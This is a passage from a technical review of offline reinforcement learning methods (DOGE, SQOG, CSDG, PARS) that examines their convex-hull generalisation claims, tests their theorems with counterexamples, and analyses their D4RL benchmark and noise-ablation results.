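The most direct test of generalisation is the AntMaze experiment that deleted the data from two areas of the maze, about a tenth of each dataset. In the medium maze, each area was 9 units long and 2 wide. The table shows the scores before and after the deletion. "Play" and "diverse" are two ways of choosing starting points and goals when collecting the data.

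| Maze | CQL | IQL | DOGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 65.2 → 10.7 | 70.4 → 10.2 | 80.6 → 33.2 |
| Medium, diverse | 54.0 → 8.5 | 74.6 → 7.6 | 77.6 → 40.2 |
| Large, play | 18.8 → 0 | 43.5 → 1.0 | 48.2 → 22.4 |
| Large, diverse | 31.6 → 0 | 45.6 → 5.2 | 36.4 → 14.6 |

DOGE lost between 48% and 60% of its score, while CQL and IQL lost at least 84%. DOGE's scores also varied widely across seeds. In the medium mazes, they averaged 33.2 and 40.2, with standard deviations of 27.3 and 32.9, so some runs probably scored well and others very poorly.

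This shows that DOGE can cross gaps that other methods fail to cross, but it doesn't test the hull. The deletion removed states, while DOGE's constraint applies to actions, and only in recorded states during training. To cross a gap, the policy network has to produce good actions in states where it was never trained. The missing areas lie between recorded trajectories, but so do the maze walls, and a hull of positions would include both.

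### Changing the threshold

Li and colleagues also set G to different quantiles of g over the recorded pairs in each training batch. The total score over the 12 locomotion datasets was 516 at the 30% quantile, 769 at the default, 748 at 70%, 716 at 90% and 606 at 100%. The strictest limit was the most harmful. At 30%, the penalty multiplier λ grew without settling on some datasets, and staying within the limit took priority over raising the Q-value. The loosest limit led to overestimated values and large differences between seeds. On the Hopper dataset that gives DOGE its lead over CQL, it reduced the average score from 98.6 to 32.9, with a standard deviation of 54.3.

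Because g is convex, the actions below any threshold form a convex set, so if that set contains all the recorded actions, it also contains their hull. In a single state, this requires a threshold at least as high as the highest g among the recorded actions, which is the equivalent of the 100% setting. That setting did much worse than the default, which keeps the policy closer to the middle of the data. The comparison is inexact because DOGE pools the values of g from many states and enforces the limit only on average. Still, DOGE's best results come from a boundary that, on the one-dimensional examples, can be considerably tighter than the hull.

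Later papers have done little to check DOGE's scores independently. Yao and colleagues build on its theory and compare their method with it, but they take its scores from the original paper. Yang and colleagues' 2026 method also relies on the hull and its neighbourhood, but DOGE is not among the 11 methods they compare it with in their main benchmark. A replication would be fairly easy. A million training steps on a robot dataset took Li and colleagues less than 50 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and the code that Li, Zhan and colleagues (2023) released as *DOGE* includes a setting for the mazes with missing data.

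## SQOG: extending the boundary to a neighbourhood of the hull

DOGE performed best with a boundary that can be considerably tighter than the hull. Yao and colleagues (ICLR 2025) moved the boundary outwards instead. They extended DOGE's first theorem to a zone around the hull and built SQOG (Smooth Q-function OOD Generalization), an algorithm that trains the Q-function on unseen actions there.

The hull and this zone together form the convex hull and its neighbourhood (CHN), which contains every state-action pair within a distance ρ of the hull. The definition permits any ρ up to the diameter of the hull, which is the largest distance between two recorded pairs. For their first result, Yao and colleagues set ρ to the largest distance from any point in the hull to its nearest recorded pair, which is the size of the biggest gap in the data.

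With this choice, sparser data can give a larger "safe" region. If a car's recorded steering values are −1 and 1, the point between them farthest from the data is 0, so ρ is 1 and the CHN runs from −2 to 2. Adding recorded values at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 reduces ρ to 0.25, so the CHN runs only from −1.25 to 1.25.

Ordinary Q-learning can diverge even when its actions stay inside the CHN. In the one-state problem, where the recorded actions are 0 and 1, ρ is 0.5 and the CHN extends to 1.5. At a discount of 0.9, action 1.5 multiplies the estimate by 1.35 at each backup, or by about 20 over ten backups. With ρ at its permitted maximum of 1, the CHN includes action 2, which multiplied the estimate by 357.

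### Distance to the hull and distance to the data

Yao and colleagues justify the CHN with two "safety guarantees". The first limits how much the learned value can differ between a point and the nearest recorded pair. It uses DOGE's bound for idealised, infinitely wide networks, which grows with the distance d between the point and that pair. Inside the hull, d is at most the hull's diameter, and in the surrounding zone, they claim, it is at most ρ.

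That claim conflates distance from the hull with distance from the nearest recorded pair. Suppose the recorded pairs are (0, 0) and (2, 0). The hull is the line segment between them, and ρ is 1 because the segment's midpoint is 1 away from both pairs. The point (1, 1) is 1 away from the hull, so it belongs to the CHN, but it is √2, or about 1.41, away from each recorded pair.

The triangle inequality repairs the proof. Let c be the point of the hull closest to a query x. The distance from x to c is at most ρ, and some recorded pair lies within ρ of c, so that pair is within 2ρ of x, and the limit on the change in value at most doubles. No factor smaller than 2 works in general. For example, suppose the data are a dense row of points from (−3, −1) to (3, −1), plus (−3, 0) and (3, 0). The biggest gap is about 1, and the point (0, 1) is 1 away from the hull but 2 away from the nearest data.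 Yang and colleagues prove a more general version for actions, in which the distance to the data is at most the distance to the hull plus the biggest gap.

The repaired guarantee still doesn't justify stopping at the edge of the CHN, because the same formula applies on both sides. With data at (0, 0) and (2, 0), the bound is tighter at (−1.1, 0), which is outside the CHN but 1.1 away from the data, than at (1, 1), which is inside but about 1.4 away. The guarantee also covers only the change in the network's output, which is one of the three parts of the error at an unseen point.

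### Continuity of the learned and the true values

The second guarantee is that the learned Q-function is uniformly continuous on the CHN, which means that for any tolerance there is a distance such that the values of any two points closer than that differ by less than the tolerance. Yao and colleagues infer that the values of unseen actions in the CHN are easy to learn from those of their recorded neighbours.

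By a standard theorem of analysis, every continuous function on a closed and bounded set has this property. The set of all allowed actions in a robot task is also closed and bounded, so the guarantee holds there as well as on the CHN. The guarantee also doesn't limit how steep the function is. In the one-state problem, Q(a) = w · a is uniformly continuous for every w. When w is 1, two actions within 0.1 of each other have values within 0.1. After ten harmful backups w is 357, and the actions must be within about 0.0003 of each other for their values to be that close.

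Proposition 3, where Yao and colleagues use the guarantee, has a further problem. They argue that the learned value of a recorded action is a suitable target for a nearby unseen action. The target's error combines the error in the recorded action's learned value with the difference between the two actions' true values. If each is below ε/2, the total is below ε. To bound the difference in true values, they cite the continuity result, but that result is about the learned function, not the true one.

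According to an appendix of the SQOG paper, the true values in these robot simulations "could be irregular or even stepwise". The argument fails at such a step. If steering at 0.30 just clears a tree, at a cost of 10, and steering at 0.29 hits it, at a cost of 100, copying the cost from one action to the other produces an error of 90, although the actions are only 0.01 apart.

### One hull for all states, or one for each

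The CHN is built from state-action pairs, but SQOG requires a way to determine which actions it may generalise to in a given state. In an appendix, Yao and colleagues consider building a separate hull and neighbourhood from the actions recorded in each state. They reject this option because they find it less elegant and because the regions for different states may not connect.

A stronger reason to reject it is practical. With continuous states, the hull for one state is usually a single action, which has a diameter of zero. The radius cannot exceed the diameter, so the neighbourhood is empty and no unseen action qualifies.

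The joint hull avoids this but creates a problem with units. A pair's distance from the hull depends on the units used for the states, even though rescaling a coordinate doesn't change whether the pair is inside, because the weighted averages are rescaled with it. For example, if a state includes a speed, a pair that is 0.5 outside the hull in that direction when speed is in metres per second is 50 outside when it is in centimetres per second. PRDC has an adjustable weight for state differences, but the definition of the CHN does not.

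For each state, Yang and colleagues form the hull of the actions recorded in the k nearest states. With k = 1 this is again a single action, and when k covers the whole dataset it is the hull of every recorded action. Intermediate values of k play a similar role to HEDGER's restriction to nearby points. But if the neighbours include swerves in both directions, the hull still contains the action of driving into the tree.

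### The Smooth Bellman Operator

To give unseen actions sensible values, Yao and colleagues define a modified backup, the Smooth Bellman Operator. It has one rule for recorded actions and another for unseen actions in the CHN:

- recorded: Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, a′)
- unseen: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, â), where â is a recorded action within a distance δ of a.

The recorded action is updated first, and the unseen one receives the result.

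A lookup table for the one-state problem shows how this stops runaway growth. Suppose δ is 1, so action 1 counts as a neighbour of action 2. Initially Q(1) = 1 and Q(2) = 2, and the policy takes action 2. The first round sets Q(1) to 0.9 · 2 = 1.8, and Q(2) is set to the same value. The two values then stay equal, so each later round shrinks both by a tenth.

Yao and colleagues prove that the operator is a γ-contraction whenever the policy's actions all lie in the CHN, meaning that each application reduces the largest difference between any two Q-functions to at most γ times its previous value. For a fixed policy, repeated application therefore converges to the same Q-function from any starting point. The argument is essentially Gordon's for averagers, because a copied value is an average with a single weight of 1.

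The operator also has the weakness of averagers. It never gives an unseen action a higher value than the recorded action whose value it copies, so a policy that maximises these values never has a reason to prefer an unseen action. SQOG was motivated by the complaint that existing methods overlook unseen actions that are better than the recorded ones, but the operator would overlook them too if applied exactly. If SQOG does find better actions, it can only be because its network only approximates the copied values.

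The operator works with distance to the data, as PRDC and DMG do, so the CHN hardly matters to its definition. A recorded pair is in the hull, so any action within δ of a recorded action in the same state is in the CHN, provided δ is no larger than ρ. The copying rule does not apply to an action in the CHN that has no recorded neighbour. For example, driving straight ahead is in the hull of the two swerves, but it is at distance 1 from both, so with δ = 0.5 there is nothing to copy.

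### Three theorems about the operator

If the recorded values are wrong, copying them spreads the error. Theorem 1 is meant to show that they are nearly right. It compares two backups of the same Q-function for the same policy, one based on the recorded transitions and the other on the true transition probabilities. They differ by at most

c₁/√n + (c₂/√n) · C · (√(m · d) + 2d),

where n is the amount of data, d is the distance between the average actions of the learned policy and the behaviour policy, m depends on the size of the inputs, and c₁, c₂ and C are constants.

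The values can be inaccurate even when the two backups differ only slightly, because both use the same Q-function, with the same overestimates. In the one-state problem, a single record of action 1 gives its exact reward and next state. The two backups are then identical, but the estimate still grows by a factor of 1.8 each time.

Yao and colleagues describe n as the size of the dataset. But their assumption concerns the estimated reward and transitions of one state-action pair, and the accuracy of those estimates depends on how often that pair occurs. In continuous data, a pair usually occurs only once, even in a dataset of a million transitions.

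The term with d has a separate flaw. Suppose steering actions of −1, 0 and 1 are worth −10, −100 and −10. A policy that chooses each with equal probability has an average value of −40. One that chooses 0 with probability 0.4, and the other two with probability 0.3 each, has an average value of −46. Both policies steer 0 on average, so d is zero, and the proof would imply that their average values are equal.

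Theorem 1 also assumes that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies is at most ε in each direction. The KL divergence of a policy π from the behaviour policy is the average, over actions drawn from π, of log(π's probability / behaviour policy's probability). It is infinite if π gives positive probability to actions that the behaviour policy never takes. The condition therefore rules out actions outside the behaviour policy's support, including any in a gap between two clusters.

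The condition does leave some room for actions that the behaviour policy could have taken but that are missing from the dataset, which Yao and colleagues also count as OOD. That room is small for rare actions. With ε = 0.1, actions that the behaviour policy takes 0.1% of the time can make up at most about 4% of the learned policy's choices. SQOG's own policy picks a single action in each state, so it cannot meet the condition when the behaviour policy is continuous, because the divergence of a single point from a continuous distribution is infinite.

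Under Theorem 2, if every action the policy takes has a recorded neighbour within δ, replacing its value with the neighbour's changes the targets for recorded actions by at most γ · C · (√(m · δ) + 2δ). Yao and colleagues call this change negligible. But SQOG changes each coordinate of an action by up to 0.5, and when δ is 0.5 the expression in brackets is 1.71 for inputs of size 1.

Theorem 3 concerns the unseen actions. It assumes that the recorded values are approximately right and that the true value of the unseen action is within ε of its neighbour's learned value. If the unseen action's estimate is more than ε from the neighbour's value, a small step towards the neighbour's value reduces the error. For example, if the neighbour's value is 10, ε is 2 and the true value is 9, an estimate of 20 improves as it moves towards 10. If the estimate is within ε of the neighbour's value, the theorem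 guarantees only that its error stays below 2ε. In the same example, an estimate of 9.1 also moves towards 10, so its error grows from 0.1 towards 1.

These steps are sound given the assumptions, and they explain how copying can correct a large overestimate. They do not show that ε is small. For two actions on either side of a crash, ε is at least 90.

### From the operator to the algorithm

SQOG does not search for neighbours. It starts from a recorded action a and adds random noise η to create an unseen action nearby. Two Q-networks train on the sum of two losses, averaged over the data:

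(Q̂(s, a) − target)² + β · (Q̂(s, a + η) − Q̄(s, a))².

The target is the standard one from TD3, which takes the lower of two estimates at the next state. The bar over Q means the second term treats the recorded action's value as fixed, so it directly adjusts only the value of the noisy action. The noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.6, clipped to between −0.5 and 0.5 in each coordinate, so about 40% of the draws in each coordinate land exactly on a limit. The locomotion actions range from −1 to 1. β is usually 0.5.

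SQOG uses the policy objective of TD3+BC, which rewards high Q-values and penalises the squared distance from the recorded action. A parameter α sets the weight of the Q-values, and Yao and colleagues set it to 150 on most tasks, compared with the standard 2.5 in TD3+BC. The penalty therefore has far less influence in SQOG, and a comparison between the two algorithms measures the combined effect of this change and the smoothing term.

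The algorithm also departs from the operator when the policy picks an unseen action at the next state, which is where the danger arises. The operator replaces that action's value with a neighbour's, but SQOG leaves it unchanged in the target because it is hard to tell whether an action is OOD. The contraction proof therefore does not cover the algorithm, though Yao and colleagues expect the extra loss to make such values more accurate as training goes on.

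In the one-state problem, with each round minimising the SQOG loss exactly,

new w = (γ · a′ + β) / (1 + β + 2βσ²) · w,

where σ² is the variance of the noise, about 0.146. At a discount of 0.9, the estimate now shrinks as long as a′ is below 1.27, compared with 1.11 without the smoothing term. If the policy takes action 2, ten rounds multiply the estimate by about 28 instead of 357. Smoothing widens the safe margin and slows the growth, but it does not guarantee convergence.

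The two swerves cause a different problem. Noise of at most 0.5 cannot turn −1 or 1 into 0, so SQOG does not directly train the value of driving straight ahead. But it flattens the value around both swerves, which makes a smooth network likely to give similar values to the actions between them. The imitation penalty also pulls the policy towards 0, the average of the recorded actions, and SQOG does not measure the gap between the two swerves.

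### The pendulum check

To test whether the learned values are accurate, Yao and colleagues used a simulated double pendulum that an agent balances with a single force. They trained a policy online, collected a million transitions from it and picked the two most frequent states. In each state, they estimated the true value of every action from −1 to 1, in steps of 0.01, by running 1,000 simulated trajectories per action. They then compared these estimates with the values learned by SQOG and TD3+BC.

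In the first state, the best action lay between −0.5 and 0.5, a region between recorded actions where data was sparse. In the second, it lay between 0.3 and 1, which the paper places just outside the hull. TD3+BC misjudged the values in both regions, while SQOG's curves followed the true ones closely in most places.

The experiment shows that a good action can lie in a gap, as the terrible one does in the tree example. It also compares learned values with actual returns, which Li and colleagues did not do in their tests on robot data. But the two frequent states it uses are a favourable sample, and the plots scale all values to between 0 and 1, which hides part of the error, as in DOGE's random-walk plots. A Q-function that is twice as high as it should be everywhere can look perfect. Yao and colleagues also identify the hull in each plot from the actions recorded around that one state, whereas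 their theory uses the joint hull of all state-action pairs, so an action outside the plotted hull can still be inside the joint hull.

In a follow-up test on three robot datasets, the difference between learned and true values fell during training. This test also used normalised values, so it does not show the absolute error.

### Benchmark scores

Yao and colleagues tested SQOG on the same 12 D4RL locomotion datasets as DOGE. The closest competing algorithm was MCQ, an earlier method that uses a generative model of the recorded actions to set cautious targets for unrecorded ones.

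| Method | Average D4RL score | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 58.2 | 0.4 |
| DOGE | 64.1 | 0.9 |
| MCQ | 68.4 | 8.0 |
| SQOG | 70.7 | 0.4 |

SQOG had the highest score on eight of the 12 datasets, and its average was 70.3 when run with eight random seeds instead of four. It beat DOGE on nine datasets. Its lead over MCQ comes from the Hopper data of a partly trained policy, where SQOG scored 100.6 and MCQ 73.6, and the two are level on the other 11 datasets combined. SQOG has a much clearer advantage in speed, as it trains 20 times faster than MCQ.

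The comparison leaves out PRDC and DMG, two methods that don't use a hull and that each averaged about 72 on these datasets in their own papers.

On four mazes in which a point moves in two dimensions, SQOG averaged 124.7 and MCQ 102.2. On eight tasks with a simulated robot hand, SQOG's total was 149.6 and MCQ's 123.3. Almost all of SQOG's total came from the two pen-twirling tasks. On the other six, which include opening a door and hammering a nail, it scored 2.9 in all, so it barely improved on random behaviour.

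These results depend on careful tuning of α. On six locomotion datasets, SQOG averaged 79.7 with α at 150, but 70.8 at 100 and 68.2 at 200. On one Walker2d dataset, raising α from 150 to 200 cut the score from 88.3 to 42.4. Such a narrow optimum would be hard to find offline.

Adding the smoothing term to another algorithm is a better test of it. Yao and colleagues reimplemented BRAC, which penalises the KL divergence from an estimated behaviour policy, and ran it with and without the term. Adding the term raised the average score on the six datasets from 23.4 to 67.9. The score rose from 3.6 to 90.9 on the Hopper data from a partly trained policy, and the average on the two pen tasks rose from 23.8 to 69.4. Smoothing evidently made a failing algorithm work, but the improved BRAC scored only slightly higher than plain TD3+BC, whose published scores on the same six datasets average 63.1.

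### Leaving the neighbourhood, or smoothing too much

The experiment that comes closest to testing the boundary varies the size of the noise. If the CHN marks the limit of safe generalisation, performance should fall when the noise moves actions outside it. The table gives SQOG's averages on the six datasets. The typical size is the root mean square of the clipped noise in one coordinate. The last column leaves out the Hopper "medium-replay" dataset, which comes from an agent's training history.

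| Standard deviation, clip | Typical size | Average score | Without Hopper medium-replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 30.8 | 32.5 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.18 | 51.8 | 58.3 |
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.38 | 79.7 | 75.5 |
| 1.0, 0.7 | 0.56 | 64.1 | 72.1 |
| 2.0, 1.0 | 0.86 | 56.2 | 62.0 |

With no noise, the smoothing term compares each value with itself and has no effect. This leaves TD3+BC with a much weaker imitation penalty, which averages 30.8, less than half the score of the standard version. So the smoothing term allows a weaker imitation penalty without ruining the policy. Together, the two changes improve on standard TD3+BC by about 17 points. The 49-point gain in the table is relative to the noise-free version.

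Yao and colleagues attribute the fall at high noise to actions outside the CHN. They did not measure whether the noisy actions were outside it, and their explanation cannot be tested because they give no value for the radius ρ. In a task with six action dimensions, such as Walker2d, noise clipped at 1 can move an action by at most √6, or about 2.45. The definition permits a radius of 2.45 if two recorded pairs are at least that far apart, which is possible because their actions alone can differ by up to 4.9. Every allowed action that the noise produces would then be inside the CHN.

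Over-smoothing would produce the same fall. The extra loss pulls the value at a + η towards the value at a, which flattens the Q-function, and larger noise flattens it more. For a function that is linear in a single action, the effect has an exact form. If the true slope is k and the recorded actions have variance v, the learned slope is

k · v / (v + βσ²).

With v = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the learned slope is 87% of the true one at the smallest non-zero noise, 58% at SQOG's default, 39% at the next level and 21% at the highest. If a policy is trained to balance the Q-function against imitation, a smaller slope moves it less towards better actions. This calculation assumes the true function is linear everywhere, so leaving the hull is harmless and the smoothing alone reduces the slope.

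When Yao and colleagues replaced the clipped Gaussian with uniform noise over the same range, the average fell from 79.7 to 49.9. Uniform noise cannot leave the CHN by a larger margin, but it smooths less because its typical size is only 0.29, compared with 0.38. The drop is consistent with the explanation that too little smoothing leaves the loosely constrained policy unstable, while too much hides the differences between actions. Yao and colleagues suggest instead that uniform noise spreads its samples too thinly over the regions that matter.

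The data cannot settle the question, partly because the results depend heavily on one dataset. On the Hopper medium-replay data, SQOG scored 100.9 at the default noise and between 19 and 27 at every other setting, whether lower or higher. Without this dataset, the drop from the default to the next level shrinks from 15.6 points to 3.4. The best setting also varies by dataset, with SQOG doing best with more noise than the default on the two Walker2d datasets, less on one HalfCheetah dataset, and none on another.

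A direct test would hold the amount of smoothing constant and vary only whether the noisy actions lie in the hull. The linear programme for hull membership is easy to adapt for this by minimising the squared distance between the weighted average and the query instead of requiring them to be equal. Yao and colleagues call computing the CHN exactly impractical and unnecessary, but checking a sample of noisy actions does not require computing the whole region.

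### A successor from 2026

Yang and colleagues keep the CHN as a geometric reference and change how unseen actions enter training. Their method, CSDG, drops SQOG's extra loss and uses the target

r + γ · [V(s′) + λ · (S(s′) − V(s′))].

V is a value computed from recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones. S is the average Q-value of two copies of the policy's action, one with a little noise added and one with more. With λ = 0.25, a quarter of the target comes from S and the rest from V, much as in DMG.

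They prove that this backup is a contraction when the rule for choosing the action and the noise are fixed. They also bound the difference between its final values and those of purely in-sample learning by γλe/(1 − γ), where e is the largest final difference between S and V. At the discount of 0.99 used in the experiments, this is about 25e. The bound limits how far the values can depart from a cautious estimate, but not how far either estimate can be from the true values.

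CSDG does not test hull membership in practice either. It adds noise to the policy's action, which may already be outside the hull, so the noisy action's distance from the hull is at most the policy action's distance plus the size of the noise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not track this geometry during training.

On the 12 locomotion datasets, they reported totals of 821.5 for MCQ, 848.2 for SQOG, 860.8 for DMG and 875.6 for CSDG, which average 68 to 73 points per dataset. When they added CSDG to the in-sample method XQL, its total over nine datasets rose from 725 to 779, less than the 793 that Mao and colleagues reported for DMG. They also compared unnormalised value estimates with simulated returns, a comparison that SQOG's normalised plots did not allow, and found that CSDG had the smallest bias of four methods on one Hopper dataset.

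Yang and colleagues repeated the noise experiment at the same four non-zero levels, applying them to the larger of CSDG's two kinds of noise. On the three datasets that appear in both experiments, all from partly trained policies, SQOG averages 62, 81, 78 and 71 as the noise increases, while CSDG averages 83, 83, 81 and 79. If leaving the hull were the whole explanation, CSDG's scores should fall at least as much, because its noise starts from the policy's action instead of a recorded one. The smaller decline fits over-smoothing, since CSDG has no loss that pulls unseen values towards recorded ones. But λ also protects CSDG from bad values outside the hull, so the comparison does not rule out either explanation. On two large AntMaze datasets, CSDG's average fell from 58.6 at the default noise to 40.8 at the next level up.

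## PARS: what value networks do outside the hull

SQOG's noise sweep left open whether large noise did harm because it left the hull or because it smoothed too much. Other researchers have studied more directly what a value network does beyond its data, and their findings help explain why the highest estimates so often lie at the limits of the action range. These findings also led to PARS, an offline algorithm that a team at LG AI Research and the Korean university KAIST introduced in *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025).

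### Straight lines beyond the data

Most value networks use ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with 0. Along a straight path through the input space, the output of a unit in the first hidden layer is a line with at most one kink. A finite network has finitely many kinks along any such path, so its output eventually becomes a straight line, but this doesn't establish how far along the path the last kink is.

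Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove a rate for networks with one hidden layer in the NTK regime, trained with squared error. Take a direction v from the origin and a point tv far along it. The slope of the network between that point and one slightly further out,

[f(tv + hv) − f(tv)] / h,

approaches a constant as t grows, and the gap between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. In experiments with finite networks of various depths and widths, the output straightened almost as soon as it left the training range. A linear fit to the predictions there always explained more than 99% of their variance.

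The theorem describes the network along rays from the origin, where the state and the action grow together, but a policy varies the action while the state stays the same. Along each ray, the network's slope eventually becomes constant. That slope depends on the training data and the direction, and it may differ from the slope at the edge of the data.

Such a network can be right far outside the data only if the true function is nearly linear there. Xu and colleagues found that their networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. Even for a linear function, the data have to cover every direction from the origin. With enough data of this kind, the network recovers the function everywhere. When the researchers restricted some inputs to one sign or held one input constant, the errors outside the data became much larger.

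Suppose that actions range from −1 to 1, the data cover −0.5 to 0.5, and the true value of action a is 1 − 4(a − 0.6)². At a = 0.5, the upper edge of the data, the value is 0.96 and rises with a slope of 0.8. If the network fits the data exactly and then continues in a straight line at that slope, it gives action 1 a value of 0.96 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 1.36. A policy that maximises the estimate picks action 1, whose true value is only 0.36, and would pick 10 if the range extended that far.

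The estimate is still accurate just outside the hull. At the best action, 0.6, it is 1.04 and the true value is 1. The problem comes from maximising the estimate, which moves the chosen action along the line to the end of the allowed range.

A downward slope at the edge would have kept the policy inside, but in a task with several action dimensions, the value function has to slope downwards in every direction. A robot with six motors has 12 directions that move only one motor, two for each motor. If each of these has an independent 10% chance of sloping upwards, there is a 72% chance that at least one does.

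The PARS team checked which actions receive the highest value estimates on four D4RL datasets. They trained Q-networks with backups that used only recorded next actions, so no unseen action could distort the targets, and then searched for the action with the highest estimate in each state. On the Hopper data, the recorded actions averaged 62% of the maximum length (the length of an action with every coordinate at its limit), and the highest-valued actions averaged 95%. On the other three datasets, the recorded actions averaged 81% to 84%, and the highest-valued ones 98% or 99%.

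The team concludes that these actions lie outside the hull, but their average length does not establish that. Actions drawn uniformly from the whole range would average at most 58% of the maximum length. The recorded actions on the last three datasets were therefore already unusually close to the limits, and their hull may cover much of the range. The measurement also did not include true values, so some of the extreme actions may have been good.

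### Updates that move their own target

Bootstrapping can turn such an error into runaway growth. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, derive a condition for this from the neural tangent kernel k(x, x′), which measures how strongly an update at x′ also changes the prediction at x. Let x be a recorded state-action pair, and let x* be the next state together with the action that the policy takes there. The difference between the target and the estimate is

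e = r + γ · Q(x*) − Q(x).

A small training step of size η changes Q(x) by η · k(x, x) · e. Because the network uses the same weights for both inputs, it also changes Q(x*) by η · k(x*, x) · e. The new difference is therefore

e · [1 + η · (γ · k(x*, x) − k(x, x))].

If γ · k(x*, x) is greater than k(x, x), the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it, and the difference grows with every step. Yue and colleagues call this self-excitation.

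In the one-state problem, where Q(a) = w · a, the kernel of two actions is their product. For the recorded action 1 and the policy's action a′, the difference grows if γ · a′ is greater than 1, the same limit as before. With many recorded pairs, the kernel values form matrices, and estimates diverge if the matrix γ · G(X*, X) − G(X, X) has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. Training then amplifies some pattern of errors across the data.

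The condition does not involve the hull, and estimates can diverge even when every lookup is inside it. In the earlier example with four states on a line, every lookup was at a recorded state. The decisive eigenvalue is the sum of (γx* − x) · x over the four states, which is 0.2, so the values grow.

The theory assumes very small training steps, and it applies once the policy's actions and the relative sizes of the kernel values have stopped changing. Yue and colleagues saw both stop changing in D4RL tasks after a period of training, but could not explain why. The analysis also leaves out policy constraints and the slowly updated copies of the Q-network that many algorithms use to compute targets.

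Within these limits, the theory's predictions were accurate. In a small task with no rewards, it predicts that the inverse of the estimated value falls linearly to zero, where the estimate becomes infinite. Yue and colleagues fitted the line to steps 450 to 500, predicted a collapse at step 605, and saw training collapse there. For a three-layer network trained with Adam, a widely used optimiser, the theory predicts that the estimate grows with the cube of the number of steps, and diverging runs on D4RL data followed that curve.

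Distant actions are particularly dangerous because the kernel of a ReLU network between x and λx grows roughly in proportion to λ. In one network with two inputs, when the prediction at (0.1, 0.2) changed, the prediction at (4, 4) changed about 4.5 times as much. The estimate for an extreme action can therefore be the highest and also change the most when the network is updated at recorded actions. When values diverged in the D4RL experiments, the policy's actions moved to the edge of the range.

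### Layer normalisation and its bound

Layer normalisation limits how a network responds to distant inputs. In each hidden layer, it subtracts the layer's average from every unit's value and divides the results by their standard deviation. The values 0, 2, 4 and 2 become −1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0, and so do the same values multiplied by 1,000. Most versions then apply a learned scale and shift to each unit, which the following derivation leaves out.

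A normalised layer ψ with d units always has length √d, unless all its values are equal. Suppose the network applies ReLU to this layer and then takes a weighted sum with weights w. ReLU only replaces negative values with zero, so it cannot make the layer longer. The output therefore satisfies

|Q(s, a)| = |w · relu(ψ)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖relu(ψ)‖ ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖ψ‖ = √d · ‖w‖.

This holds for every state and action, however far from the data. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, give the bound as ‖w‖, which would require the normalised layer's output to have length 1. With the usual definition of layer normalisation and 256 units, the bound is 16 times as large.

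Their algorithm learns online but takes half of each training batch from old data. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, they reduced the old data to 22 expert demonstrations. The algorithm still did better than earlier methods with layer normalisation, but made no progress on any of the tasks without it.

Layer normalisation also helps offline algorithms, mainly when data are scarce. When Yue and colleagues kept a random 1% of the transitions in nine locomotion datasets, it raised CQL's total score from 50 to 300 and TD3+BC's from 70 to 228. On the full datasets, it made little difference to the scores. In a check on two datasets with three random seeds, *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that TD3+BC trained faster and more steadily when its value network included layer normalisation.

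A bounded value estimate can still be wrong. The bound grows with ‖w‖, which training can increase, so estimates can still grow over time. The bound can also be far above the values in the data. If ‖w‖ is 2 and the last hidden layer has 256 units, the bound is 32. An estimate of 11 is well within that bound, but it would make the policy choose an unseen action with a true value of 0 over the best recorded action, worth 10.

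Layer normalisation made almost no difference to the average length of the highest-valued actions. The average fell from 95% to 94% of the maximum on the Hopper data and stayed the same, to the nearest percentage point, on the other three datasets.

An experiment by Yue and colleagues also suggests that bounding the output is not the main benefit of normalisation. Normalising any one hidden layer bounds the output, because later layers then receive bounded inputs. But on one large AntMaze dataset, their method scored 0 with normalisation in only the first hidden layer, 17.8 in only the last, and 72.7 in all three.

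They attribute the benefit to the kernel instead. Layer normalisation keeps the kernel between a recorded point and a distant one below a constant instead of letting it grow with distance, which makes self-excitation less likely. They offer this as an intuition, not a rigorous proof, and the constant could still be large enough for the values to diverge.

### How PARS treats unseen actions

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* divides the unseen actions in each state into those inside the hull of the recorded actions and those outside it. The team argues that a network cannot learn the true trend outside the hull, so its estimates there should stay below the highest value in the data. This rule is meant to keep the policy cautious rather than to make the estimates accurate. In the example with the best action at 0.6, a curve that turned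 down at the edge of the data would keep the policy at 0.5. The policy would then lose 0.04 compared with the best action, instead of 0.64 at the limit.

PARS applies no penalty inside the hull and relies on the network to interpolate there. The team objects to methods that penalise all unfamiliar actions, because lowering values between recorded actions can also lower the values of the recorded actions. The team fitted a network with layer normalisation to two separate clusters of data, and the network produced a smooth surface between them. For a car that swerves left or right around a tree, a surface like this could give driving straight ahead about the same value as swerving.

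The algorithm never computes a hull. It adds two changes to TD3+BC that should make the values fall somewhere beyond the data.

### Why larger rewards change the values outside

One change is to multiply every reward by a constant c, which ranges from 5 to 10,000 in the main experiments, and use layer normalisation in the value network. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number changes how the network learns but not which policy is best.

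A newly initialized network outputs values near zero everywhere. Training with positive targets raises the values of recorded actions. It also raises the values of other actions, to the extent that the kernel links them to the recorded ones. If the link to distant actions is weak, their values stay near zero, below those of the recorded actions. PARS is designed to weaken this link.

The team explains the effect of scaling with an analogy. If five flat steps approximate the line y = x between 0 and 1, the error is at most 0.2. For y = 5x, five steps give an error of up to 1, and reducing it to 0.2 takes 25 steps. Larger targets should therefore make the network distinguish more finely between inputs.

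The analogy is incomplete, because the error is one-fifth of the function's range in both cases. Layer normalisation also does not prevent a network from producing values five times as large by multiplying its final weights by five. The cause may instead be how training proceeds. Adam changes each weight by a similar amount per step regardless of the scale of the errors, so larger targets take longer to reach, and the hidden layers have more time to change.

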